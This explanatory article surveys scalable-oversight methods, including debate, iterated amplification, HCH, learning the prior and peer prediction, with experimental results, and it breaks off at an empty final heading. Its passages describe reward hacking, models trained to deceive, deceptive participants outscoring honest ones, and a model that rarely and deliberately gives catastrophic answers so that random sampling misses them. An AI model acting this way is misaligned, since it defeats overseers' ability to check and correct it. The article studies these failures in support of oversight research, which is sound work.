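# Debate and amplification as scalable oversight: training models to predict a better-informed judge

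## What it means to predict a better-informed judge

Debate and amplification are methods for training AI models on work that their human supervisors could not check unaided. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it. In amplification, the judge gets helpers, usually copies of a model that answer smaller questions. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both methods in 2018, and both rest on the same idea. A person with five minutes will often misjudge a difficult answer, but the verdict should improve if that person has a week, the relevant documents and someone to point out the weak spots. Developers would therefore train the model on a prediction of the verdict the person would reach with that extra time and help.

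### Training on judgements

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. That alone does not make a useful assistant, so developers then train the model on judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The main model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), explains that developers use judgements because people find it easier, faster and cheaper to rate an answer than to write a good one.

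A newer variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), replaces the human raters with a language model that reads each answer and scores it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe having each generation of models judge the next as a natural path for AI development.

The judge is the person or model whose verdict on an answer serves as the training signal. A trusted model is one whose judgement people have chosen to rely on, usually because it is weaker than the model being trained or because they have already tested it, but that choice can be mistaken.

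In RLHF, no human sees most of the answers that the reward model scores, so each score is a prediction of what a rater would have preferred. Debate and amplification also use predicted judgments, but the judge being predicted is better informed.

### Where judging fails

This kind of training can only be as good as the judge. Google DeepMind's plan gives the example of a model that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that such a contract does what the client wanted, and training requires verdicts on many contracts, so some reviewers will skim.

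When a judge skims, the mistakes do harm because training favours whatever earns the judge's approval. Even if the judge assesses 95 of every 100 ordinary answers correctly, the five mistakes include wrong answers that the judge approved. Gaining a high score by exploiting such errors instead of doing the task is called reward hacking. Its usual symptoms are flattery, bragging and confident misstatement. Kenton and colleagues recorded a case on mathematics problems in which the reward went up while the share of correct answers went down. A model can reward hack without intending to. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that a system trained on human verdicts might have no notion of truth apart from what people call the best answer.

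Irving and Askell also distinguish several reasons why people judge badly. People may be biased or hasty, or they may lack knowledge. For example, a rater may need to know both medicine and law to decide whether an injury amounts to malpractice. Some questions, such as the best design for a city's transit system, take more computation than a person can do in their head. Sometimes the right answer depends on the customs of a particular community, so the outcome depends on who is asked and how.

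Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) shows how the definition has shifted by quoting a 2016 version about making good use of a limited amount of human oversight and a 2022 version about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A method can make up for supervisors' lack of time, the problem in the 2016 version, without making up for their lack of ability, the problem in the 2022 version.

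### The judge one would like to have

Irving and Askell use a thought experiment to describe a judge who would be good enough. They imagine pointing out a person's biases in a way that helps the person avoid them, giving the person access to all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think, and then taking the person's answer. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell are unsure that the notion is well defined for actual humans, whose moral judgements come from a messy mixture of processes rather than a rational core with some errors on top.

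Google DeepMind's plan sets a more modest standard, which is feedback as good as a human could give if they understood all of the AI system's reasons for an output and could reflect on the decision without limit. This judge doesn't have to know everything, only the information behind the model's output, so the standard rises as models improve.

Both are ideals that nobody can consult. In practice, the better-informed judge is the same judge with more time, evidence, arguments or help, in a definite amount that someone can actually provide, such as four hours with the source documents or ten minutes with a good critic. Not all of the help has to come from AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists careful selection and training of judges, interfaces that direct reviewers to the important decisions, and structured group deliberation such as the Delphi method. People need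 to be able to carry out the better-informed judgement at least occasionally, because otherwise nobody can check the predictions against real verdicts and keep them accurate.

### The recipe

Start with two ways of judging the same questions. The cheap one is affordable every time, for instance a model's immediate guess. The expensive one is better but far too slow for routine use. The recipe connects them:

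1. Draw a random sample of the questions.
2. Run the expensive judgement on the sample only.
3. Train a model to predict the expensive verdicts.
4. Use its predictions as the verdicts on all the other questions.
5. Give the trained model to the judge as an assistant, which should make the next expensive judgement better than the last, and begin again.

Paul Christiano described the sampling part in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Each time an automated system needs feedback on a decision, it predicts what a human would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. It also consults the human at random, perhaps once in 100,000 times. One person can therefore oversee many machines, and can spend hours on a decision that a machine made in a second, because the machine doesn't wait for the reply. A committee could take the person's place, and Christiano even considers using a whole democracy.

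The last step of the recipe turns a way of saving money into a way of improving the judge. Write J(k) for the judgement procedure in round k, and M(k) for the model that people have trained to predict its verdicts. Then

J(k+1) = Amplify(J(k), M(k)), with M(k+1) trained to predict J(k+1).

Amplify stands for any procedure that takes a judge and a model and returns a judge with more help. The judge might ask copies of the model subquestions or listen to two copies debate. Distillation means training M(k+1) to give in one step the answer that J(k+1) took hours to work out. The notation follows Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Amp(M) there denotes a human answering a question with access to a model M, and developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M).

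Repeating the loop lets each verdict draw on more work. Suppose J(0) is a person with four hours, and M(0) predicts that person's verdicts perfectly. In the next round, the same person has four hours and can put ten subquestions to M(0). Each reply stands in for four hours of work, so the verdict rests on the equivalent of 44 hours. Another round raises this to 444. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a scheme of this kind for tasks too complicated for a human to evaluate directly. It builds the training signal from answers to easier subproblems.

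A judge who relies on M(0) can pass its mistakes on to M(1), and assistance does not always improve a judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave an AI assistant to people who were checking the facts in AI-written answers. Their accuracy rose, but they relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its own label, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. The equation above assumes that Amplify returns a better judge, which needs to be measured for each procedure.

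### A thousand questions

Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions, and a careful verdict on each takes four hours. Judging them all would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person, but judging 50 would take only 200 hours, or five weeks.

The order of events matters here. The predictor commits itself to a verdict on all 1,000 questions. Only then does the developer draw 50 at random, have the judge work through them, and penalise the predictor for each disagreement. Let e(q) be the penalty that the predictor would incur on question q if the judge examined it. Every question has a 50 in 1,000 chance of selection, so the expected total penalty is

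0.05 × (the sum of e(q) over all 1,000 questions).

A predictor that minimises this quantity minimises its total error on the whole set, because errors on any question add to it, including the 950 that nobody will judge. By judging only 5% of the questions, the developer gets a training signal that pushes the predictor in the same direction as judging all of them would, though with more noise.

The sum covers all 1,000 questions only because the sample is random. If the judge picks the 50 shortest questions, or the predictor can tell which ones will come up, the sum no longer includes the others and the predictor has no incentive to get them right. Christiano says that in his version, the predictor must be unable to foresee how the coin will land.

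The careful verdict also has to be good. If a polished error fools the judge as easily after four hours of reading as after five minutes, the predictor will learn to reproduce the error. Christiano observes that with a strong predictor, every failure of the system is either a failure of prediction or one that would have happened under human oversight anyway. How reassuring this is depends on how well human oversight would have worked.

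Training pushes a model to predict the judge accurately, but fifty verdicts may be too few for it to learn how. Christiano expects capable systems to make up for this with general knowledge, much as anyone who hears "be careful with those boxes" can guess what the speaker would think of a plan to drop them. Weaker systems would have to consult the judge more often.

The sample is also likely to miss rare mistakes. If the predictor is wrong on ten of the 1,000 questions, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten is among the 50. If it is wrong on exactly one, that chance is 95%. This is tolerable when the average error rate is what matters, but not when a single wrong answer could be ruinous, since a penalty afterwards is no help. Finally, the example treats the set of questions as fixed. In training, the model's answers change as it learns, possibly towards whatever the predictor gets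 wrong, so the developer has to keep drawing new samples.

### Four things "convergence" can mean

Defenders of these methods hope that the process converges on something good. The word covers four separate claims.

One claim is that further rounds of help eventually stop changing the verdicts, so that a judge who calls a contract's liability clause safe in round six still calls it safe in every later round. Another is that honesty is the equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. Honesty would be an equilibrium if two debaters who both quote the clause correctly would each lose by misquoting it. A third claim is that training reaches that equilibrium, which doesn't follow from a proof that it exists. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic came to win nearly every game by writing at great length, until they capped its word count.

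The last claim, that the settled verdict is true, can fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the example of a diamond on a pedestal. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it in place, a model that perfectly predicts a judge who sees only the footage will answer that the diamond is there. More rounds do not help as long as every judge sees only that footage.

An argument for one of these claims does not by itself support the others, because verdicts can settle on a falsehood and a game can have both an honest and a dishonest equilibrium. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) discusses the claim that scalable oversight will converge on whatever a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful human would conclude. He objects to the inference from this that such a system could also be relied on to say what it ought to do. He argues that people are often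 wrong about what they want, and that nobody has an idealised self to consult.

### Who holds what

Irving, who co-invented debate, thinks that these methods might work but that nobody has shown they will. He told 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that the leading labs all plan on some version of scalable oversight, and that none of the methods in use definitely works at scale. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production, but this need not contradict him, since he counts any arrangement in which models help to supervise themselves as they get stronger. He stresses the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments split into steps so that nobody involved can find the faulty one. Eliezer Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic. In a public debate with Irving the same month (gustaf, 2026,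 *Transcript*), he said that current human institutions cannot align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano now thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Experimenters tend to be more hopeful, within limits. Kenton and colleagues regard their training results as encouraging for debate, while *Automated alignment is harder than you think* finds it unclear whether any of the proposals work on research tasks that are hard to check. Sam Bowman, whose talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* makes human supervision the source of trust, worries that people may keep misjudging some kinds of argument however often someone corrects them.

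## Training models to predict a slower or better-informed judge

A model can be trained to predict a trusted judge's careful verdicts without any contest between models. Two years before the debate proposal, Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, suggested running online discussions this way. A trusted moderator rates a few comments, and a model predicts how the moderator would rate the rest. Readers can still rate comments, but the model uses their ratings as evidence of what the moderator would think.

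### The case for direct prediction

The main advantage is that training doesn't reward the predictor for swaying the judge. The judge does ordinary research with documents and a search engine, and the predictor scores well only by matching the judge's conclusion. In a debate, by contrast, much of what the judge hears comes from models trained to win.

Direct prediction also works for questions that have no answer key. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a student who wants recommendations for video lectures. A lecture can look useful after 30 seconds but turn out to be full of errors once someone tracks down its sources. The student would prefer recommendations that predict the later judgment, even though that judgment is partly a matter of taste.

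*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) derives five ways in which a model trained to predict people can do better than they do. The simplest is by averaging out noise in their judgments. Suppose a judge calls a claim 60% likely on Monday and 80% likely on Friday, having learned nothing in between. A model that minimises its squared error in predicting the judge will give 70%. If the claim is true, the judge's squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the model's is 0.09. The gain is small here, but averaging out noise never makes the squared error worse than the judge's average.

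A model that learns from many people can also answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. It can combine what different people know, start from better assumptions about which patterns to expect, and pick up knowledge that people use but can't state. Cunningham cites a model trained on people's ratings of summaries, which wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. But he found little clear evidence that imitation produces answers beyond what any human could give. Averaging removes only the errors that vary, so a good predictor will copy any mistake the judge makes consistently.

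### Quick guesses and slow verdicts

Careful verdicts take a long time, so Evans and colleagues built two tasks to test whether quick verdicts could replace most of them. In the Fermi task, people judged comparisons, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, by making rough mental estimates without looking anything up. In the Politifact task, people judged whether a political statement was true, and could search the web.

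Participants gave a probability within 15 seconds on the Fermi task, then could revise it during the next 60 seconds and again during the 180 after that. The Politifact limits were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments in all.

The algorithms then had to predict slow judgments that the researchers had held back. In the harder version, the researchers also hid about 97% of the slow judgments in the training data, to imitate a developer who can collect mostly quick ones. The table shows each method's mean squared error, so lower is better.

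| Method | Fermi, all slow judgments | Fermi, about 3% | Politifact, all slow judgments | Politifact, about 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Regression on everyone's judgments of the same question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorisation, as in film recommendations | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
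| Knows the right answer, predicts full confidence in it | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Knows the right answer, predicts the average response to it | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

With all the slow judgments available, the best method's error on Fermi was 29% lower than the error from always predicting 50%. On Politifact, it was only 10% lower. With about 3% of the slow judgments, the reductions were 19% and 7%, respectively.

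The regression did well without using the wording of the question or the identity of the person answering. It only works if other people have judged the same question, at least quickly, so it would be no use on most of the questions in the recipe, which nobody has looked at. Evans and colleagues also tried language models, but with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, they struggled to train them without overfitting (fitting the quirks of the training examples). Today's language models start with far more knowledge, so the 2018 scores are weak evidence of how well they would do.

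The row for full confidence in the right answer shows that a model that knew every answer, and assumed people would know it too, did much worse than one that always said 50%. To predict a judge, a model has to know both the right answer and what the judge will fail to work out in four minutes.

Evans and colleagues acknowledged that their dataset failed as a test. The slow judgments were more accurate than the quick ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, which made differences in skill hard to tell from luck. The researchers recommended using tasks that need more research and where each extra bit of work slightly improves the answer.

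*Moderating with the Mob* provides similar evidence from news. Ordinary people and professional fact-checkers evaluated 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. Models that used the crowd's ratings identified false stories better than simple rules for combining those ratings, but not as well as the professionals. Both the models and the rules worked best with ratings from people who knew a lot about politics, which suggests that a predictor's accuracy is limited by the quality of the ratings it uses.

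### Forecasting one researcher's conclusions

The experiment in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* used human predictors. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking samples of claims in non-fiction books. She picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation, and spent three minutes roughly estimating the accuracy of each. One claim was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than the continent's did.

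Nineteen forecasters, recruited through a mailing list, then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research per claim. They didn't know which claims she would examine, so they had reason to take all ten seriously. She drew eight at random and spent six hours on them. The organisers gave her the forecasters' sources and reasoning but removed their probabilities and opinions. After making her estimates, she could see everything and revise them, but she changed none.

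The forecasters' averaged prediction had a mean log score of −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored around −4, about as bad as giving 5% to an event that happens. A group of online crowdworkers the organisers recruited afterwards for comparison also scored around −4.

That comparison is shaky because the crowdworkers put in less effort, didn't know whose conclusions they were predicting, and didn't use the more flexible kinds of probability distribution, which protect a forecaster against large losses. When the organisers plotted 95% confidence intervals, the two groups' intervals overlapped for roughly 80–90% of the experiment, according to a note in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*.

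The organisers also calculated a benefit-cost ratio of about 73% for the mailing-list group. They measured how much Van Nostrand's research improved on her three-minute estimates, calculated the share of that improvement the forecasters achieved, and divided it by the forecasters' cost as a share of hers. The forecasters cost 120% as much as she did per question, so a ratio of 73% implies that they achieved about 88% of the improvement. Per unit of money or time, they produced 73% as much improvement as she did. The crowdworkers' ratio was negative because their forecasts were further from her conclusions than her three-minute estimates were.

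The calculation treats Van Nostrand's final estimate as the truth, so the 73% measures how well people predicted her, not whether she was right about industrial Britain. She seemed consistent when she researched two of the claims for another three hours each and reread her notes on the rest a week later. But she had read the forecasters' reasoning before reaching her conclusions, so they may have influenced the verdicts they were trying to predict. The sample was also tiny, and in two smaller trial runs people had predicted her poorly.

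The ratio might improve with fewer forecasters, since most of the gain came from the first two predictions on each question. Adding more questions wouldn't help as much, because the organisers would have to raise the rewards in proportion, whereas each further prediction from a trained model costs almost nothing. The experiment suggests that outsiders can predict a careful researcher's conclusions, but the saving would have to come from replacing the human forecasters with a model.

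A judge's decisions may also be hardest to predict in the cases that matter most. The organisers imagine a crowd that predicts a venture capitalist's decisions by answering "no investment" every time, and is right in 99 cases out of 100. The one company it gets wrong could be worth more than everything else in the portfolio.

### Learning the prior

Van Nostrand could look into a claim in under an hour, but there is often far more relevant evidence than anyone could read. Suppose a hospital has a million past records, each pairing a situation x with what happened next, y, and wants forecasts for next year. The usual approach is to fit a neural network to the records and apply it to the new cases. Where next year differs from the past, the network has to extrapolate, and how it does so depends on technical details of its training.

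In effect, those details are the network's prior, meaning its beliefs before it sees any data. Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, objects that this prior is a strange one, nowhere near the beliefs of a person who had absorbed the same records. He wants people to do the extrapolating, and builds up to a method for it in stages:

1. If there are few records and few new cases, a person reads all the records and forecasts every case. This takes no machine learning.
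2. If there are many new cases, people forecast a random sample and a model supplies the rest, as in the recipe.
3. If there are too many records to read, people get a few pages of notes, z, and take them as given. The notes might contain a method for extending trends, some background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. People forecast single cases as if z were true, and separately say how plausible z is.
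4. A model f learns to predict what people would forecast given z. Alongside this, a search looks for the notes that maximise

log Prior(z) + the sum over all past records of log f(y | x, z).

5. With the winning notes in hand, f forecasts the new cases.

Prior(z) is the probability that people give the notes before checking them against the records. The other term, f(y | x, z), is the model's estimate of the probability a person who believed z would have given the outcome that actually occurred. The formula therefore rewards notes that are believable and would have led people to good forecasts in the past.

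Suppose one set of notes says that admissions rise every winter, and people give it a prior of one in 100. A rival set adds that admissions fall at full moon, and people give it a prior of one in a million. On past records, people who believed the winter notes would typically have given 60% to what happened, and people who believed the moon notes 65%. Each set's total is the natural log of its prior plus the natural log of the probability its believers would have given the records. With 100 records, the winter notes win, with a total of −55.7 against −56.9. With 1,000 records, the moon notes win, with about −445 against −515. People's initial scepticism therefore matters less as records accumulate.

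In this scheme, people can forecast a random sample of next year's cases today, because they need only the questions and not the outcomes. The rest of next year's cases come from the same pool, so f only has to interpolate from these forecasts. It never has to extrapolate from old cases to new ones, because people do that when they think about what z implies.

People and models predict reality jointly. The search tests candidate notes, z, against what really happened. People decide what each set of notes implies and how believable it is, and f makes it practical to apply their judgment a million times. As Christiano explained to a reader, f learns to predict only people's judgments, not the outcomes. A newly discovered fact that would improve the forecasts therefore has to go into z, where people can read it. If developers instead rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and penalised it for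 suspicious explanations, the explanation would not have to be the real basis of the forecast.

### Does this only move the problem back a step?

A commenter called ESRogs objected under the post that the model predicting the human forecasts is still a neural network with a strange prior, so the same problem seems to return. Christiano replied that developers can draw as many random samples of the new cases as they like, and that neural networks work fine under those conditions. A strange prior causes errors when a network is applied to cases unlike those it was trained on. Here the training cases and the remaining cases come from the same pool, and developers can measure the network's average error by asking people about a few more cases.

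Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, pointed out that a random sample can miss deliberate failures as easily as rare mistakes. Suppose people answer 1,000 questions for training and the model then answers 10,000 more. A model that deliberately gives a catastrophic answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of giving none on the training questions, and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that developers need some other method for such failures, and added that the cases will also drift between training and use.

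His reply answers the original objection, though it doesn't make the model safe. Developers need the human forecasts to know, even on average, what the right behaviour on the new cases is. They then still have to make the model do reliably what it already does most of the time, which is an ordinary machine learning problem.

### From a few pages to a library

Christiano admits that the method as described might not match a person who had spent years practising on the records, let alone a network fitted to them directly, because a few pages of notes can hold only limited information. To improve on this, he would let z grow far too large for anyone to read. People would consult it through amplification or debate, and another model would produce passages of it on demand.

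At the time, he thought this might remove one of the largest remaining conceptual obstacles to amplification and debate, but he was less hopeful in a later comment. He wrote that if z has to contain everything useful that a neural network learns, it may have to look quite a lot like the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. People would then have to reason with an object that nobody knows how to read, and he wondered whether the method was partly a reframing of the original problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* also treats how to represent these background models as the central issue.

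The same idea later became known as imitative generalisation. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* presents it as a way to supervise models that know more than people do. A model that knows things its overseers don't may be able to suggest plans that look good to them but have terrible consequences. Simply training the model to answer questions doesn't solve this, because developers can train it only on questions that people can already answer, and would have to hope that it answers the rest honestly too.

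Imitative generalisation first gives people the knowledge they need to make a judgement, in the form of notes. For example, most of the pneumonia patients in a set of X-rays might come from one hospital that stamps its scans in the corner. A network trained directly on these scans to spot pneumonia might rely on the stamp. With imitative generalisation, the notes would have to include the rule that a stamp in the corner is a sign of pneumonia. A doctor would find this rule medically absurd and wouldn't use it to diagnose patients elsewhere. The proposal depends on the quality of the notes, and it has no working method yet for knowledge that nobody can put into words or another form that people can question.

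### Peer prediction

All these schemes start from a judge people have reason to trust. Peer prediction, an older idea from economics, is meant to identify who is better informed when nobody can check the answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models.

Slides by Qiu and colleagues introduce the method with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn before it returns to its starting point? The answer is four, because going around the larger circle adds a turn to the obvious answer of three, the ratio of the radii. The puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, a US college admissions test, and its setter got it wrong. Someone who knows that the answer is four can guess that most people will say three, but someone who believes it is three has no reason to expect anyone to say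 four.

A person who can't solve a puzzle can use a simple rule to choose between two experts, Alice and Bob. The person asks both for their answers and asks each to predict the other's. If Alice predicts Bob's answer and Bob fails to predict hers, Alice is the better expert. The rule is based on the idea that someone with more information can simulate someone with less, but not the reverse.

The simple rule assumes that both are honest, reason perfectly from their evidence and share a prior, meaning that they start from the same beliefs about which answers are likely and how they go together. If they earn rewards under it, they can cheat. Alice can predict Bob sincerely and give a random answer herself, so that he can't predict her. The 2026 proposal therefore has Alice and Bob only answer the question, and leaves the predicting to a separate model, which Qiu and colleagues call the expert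 even though it may be very weak. Alice's score is

log P(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer),

where both probabilities come from the expert. Suppose the expert gives 50% to Bob's answer at first. If reading Alice's answer raises this to 80%, she earns log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If her answer misleads the expert and the probability drops to 30%, she loses 0.51. All the participants take turns in both roles, and the expert earns its own score for accurate probabilities.

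Qiu and colleagues prove that if the participants and the experts all share a prior, honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. Honesty here means reporting one's own answer, even if it is mistaken. They call the shared prior unrealistic, and show that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium without it if the pool is large and varied enough and its members' priors come from the same population. Both results cover a single participant departing from honesty, but not participants who coordinate their lies.

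Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert model used to compute those scores had only 135 million parameters. The model recovered less accuracy when the training relied on a conventional judge, a model with 7 billion parameters that was asked directly which answers were good. In separate tests, conventional judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

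Weaker experts often did better than stronger ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone and so learns little from Alice, while a weak expert has to rely on her, so lying lowers her score more. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores were even slightly negatively correlated with correct answers.

How closely the scores tracked accuracy also varied by subject. Averaged over each domain, the scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models have more similar priors in the sciences. If so, the method is weakest on contested questions, where developers would most want a substitute for a trusted judge.

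The method can also fail when many participants are deceptive. In one test with four participants, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once two of the four were deceptive. Honest answers fared better with a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Copies of a single model are the most convenient participants, but if one copy has learned to deceive, the others probably have too.

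## Iterated amplification and debate

Peer prediction tries to do without a trusted judge. Amplification and debate both keep the judge, but in amplification the judge decides what to look into, while in debate the two competing models decide.

### The amplification loop

Christiano and colleagues explain iterated amplification with the example of a city choosing between two designs for a transit system. People may judge such designs badly, and finding out how a real system performs takes about ten years. A person, H, splits the decision into smaller questions about which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of a model, X, answer these questions. H then weighs the answers, which takes value judgements as well as facts, and chooses a design.

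Amplify(H, X) denotes a person H working with copies of a model X. Developers then distil the team's answers into X, which should make X a better helper in the next round.

The scheme depends on two assumptions about people, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates with network security. The first is that people can break a task into clearly smaller parts. Someone defending a computer network, for example, could look separately at attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The second is that people can do the smallest parts themselves, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

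Nobody has time to do this for millions of training questions, so the training runs four processes at once:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, asking one subquestion at a time and reading each reply before choosing the next. The system records every decision H makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns to predict those decisions.
3. H′ takes H's place and works through many more questions, with copies of X answering its subquestions.
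4. X learns to predict the final answers.

H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine replies, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve whole problems. But H′ has to keep learning because X's replies change as X improves.

At first, X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. X learns to answer those. With X's help, H can then answer questions that split into easy ones. X learns to answer these too, and the range of questions it can answer grows as the process repeats.

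The method is appealing largely because each round needs only a small improvement. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, so it doesn't matter if a task is hard to do in parallel. Human organisations often outperform individuals even though their members have careers and departments to protect, and the copies have no such conflicts. Once trained, X doesn't have to keep splitting questions. It may find a shortcut that treats the problem as a whole, which could be much faster than solving the parts separately.

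### The ideal limit

Suppose training worked perfectly, and X answered every question exactly as H would with X's help. H would then in effect be consulting a copy of H, who could consult further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this ideal HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH":

HCH(Q) = H's answer to Q, given access to HCH.

In 2016, he thought this was the best available way to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely, though he admitted it had many problems. Nobody could run it, because if each person asks two subquestions, a tree a hundred levels deep contains more than 2^100 people. Training approximates the tree instead, and each round adds roughly one level to what X imitates.

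The equation determines an answer only if the subquestions get easier as questions are broken down further. If H handles a hard question by passing it unchanged to X and repeating the reply, then any answer X gives, even a nonsensical one, will match H's answer perfectly.

HCH could also go wrong in the ways an enormous bureaucracy does. Someone deep in the tree might ignore the assigned subquestion and send back an urgent message for the person at the top, with a good argument for passing it on. Among so many replies, the most persuasive messages will get passed furthest up the tree, whether or not they are true and even if everyone means well. The copies could, however, follow carefully designed rules to prevent this. Designing the rules takes the same effort however many copies there are, whereas a human organisation has to teach its rules to every employee.

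### Five tasks with known answers

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles. A hand-written program stood in for H and split the questions in a fixed way.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after many repeats of the same shuffle? | Follow it through half of the repeats, then through the other half | 7,000 |
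| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of linked definitions? | Look up its definition, then find the values it depends on | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | Find the first point on the route, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
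| Wildcard search | What is the total of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |

The researchers also trained a model directly on the correct answers, using ordinary supervised learning, for comparison. Amplification solved all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice as much computation per question. It needed only thousands of demonstrations of how to split a question and combine the replies, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

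The training was stable, although a model that learns from its own answers could easily have reinforced its early mistakes. X was always slightly less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was slightly less accurate on each new level of questions than X was on the level below, because it needed several correct replies at once. These losses stayed small enough for learning to continue.

However, the program never split a question badly, and it always got a correct answer when it looked up a basic fact, such as whether a link joins two points. The results are therefore no evidence that people can split up messy real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. The training questions also covered the subquestions that came up. For a real task, a developer would have to assemble training questions with the same coverage, or X would have to answer subquestions unlike any it had trained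 on.

### How errors add up

Suppose each question splits into three subquestions, and there are four levels below the top. The tree then has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps. If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99^121 ≈ 0.30.

About seven in ten trees would contain a mistake. Developers don't run the whole tree during training, because X answers the top three subquestions directly. But X learned those answers from teams that also made mistakes.

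Some mistakes don't make the final answer wrong. H may notice that two replies contradict each other, and the program in the five tasks returned a question mark when that happened. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out a further safeguard in models that call copies of themselves. Each subtask returns only its result, so muddled reasoning inside it doesn't affect the other subtasks. Neither safeguard catches a wrong result that looks plausible.

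Repeating each step helps a great deal. If three independent attempts vote, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The chance that all 121 steps are right rises to about 96%. This works because splitting a question multiplies the error rate, while voting roughly squares it. If H makes no mistakes and each of three subanswers is wrong with a small probability ε, the combined answer is wrong with a probability of about 3ε. A vote among three such answers reduces this to about 27ε², which is less than ε as long as ε is below 1 in 27, or about 4%.

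Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this approach much further. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A small OpenAI model chose each move in a separate call, and the system repeated the call until one move was k votes ahead of every other. If an attempt is right with probability p, and every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer, the winning move is right with probability

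1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If the model gets each move right with probability p = 0.99, requiring a lead of three votes gives only a 34% chance of finishing without an error, but requiring a lead of four gives 99%. The model's actual accuracy per move was higher, so a lead of three was enough, and the system completed the puzzle without a mistake. But every call included the correct strategy, so the model never had to work out how to split the problem.

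### When the errors are shared

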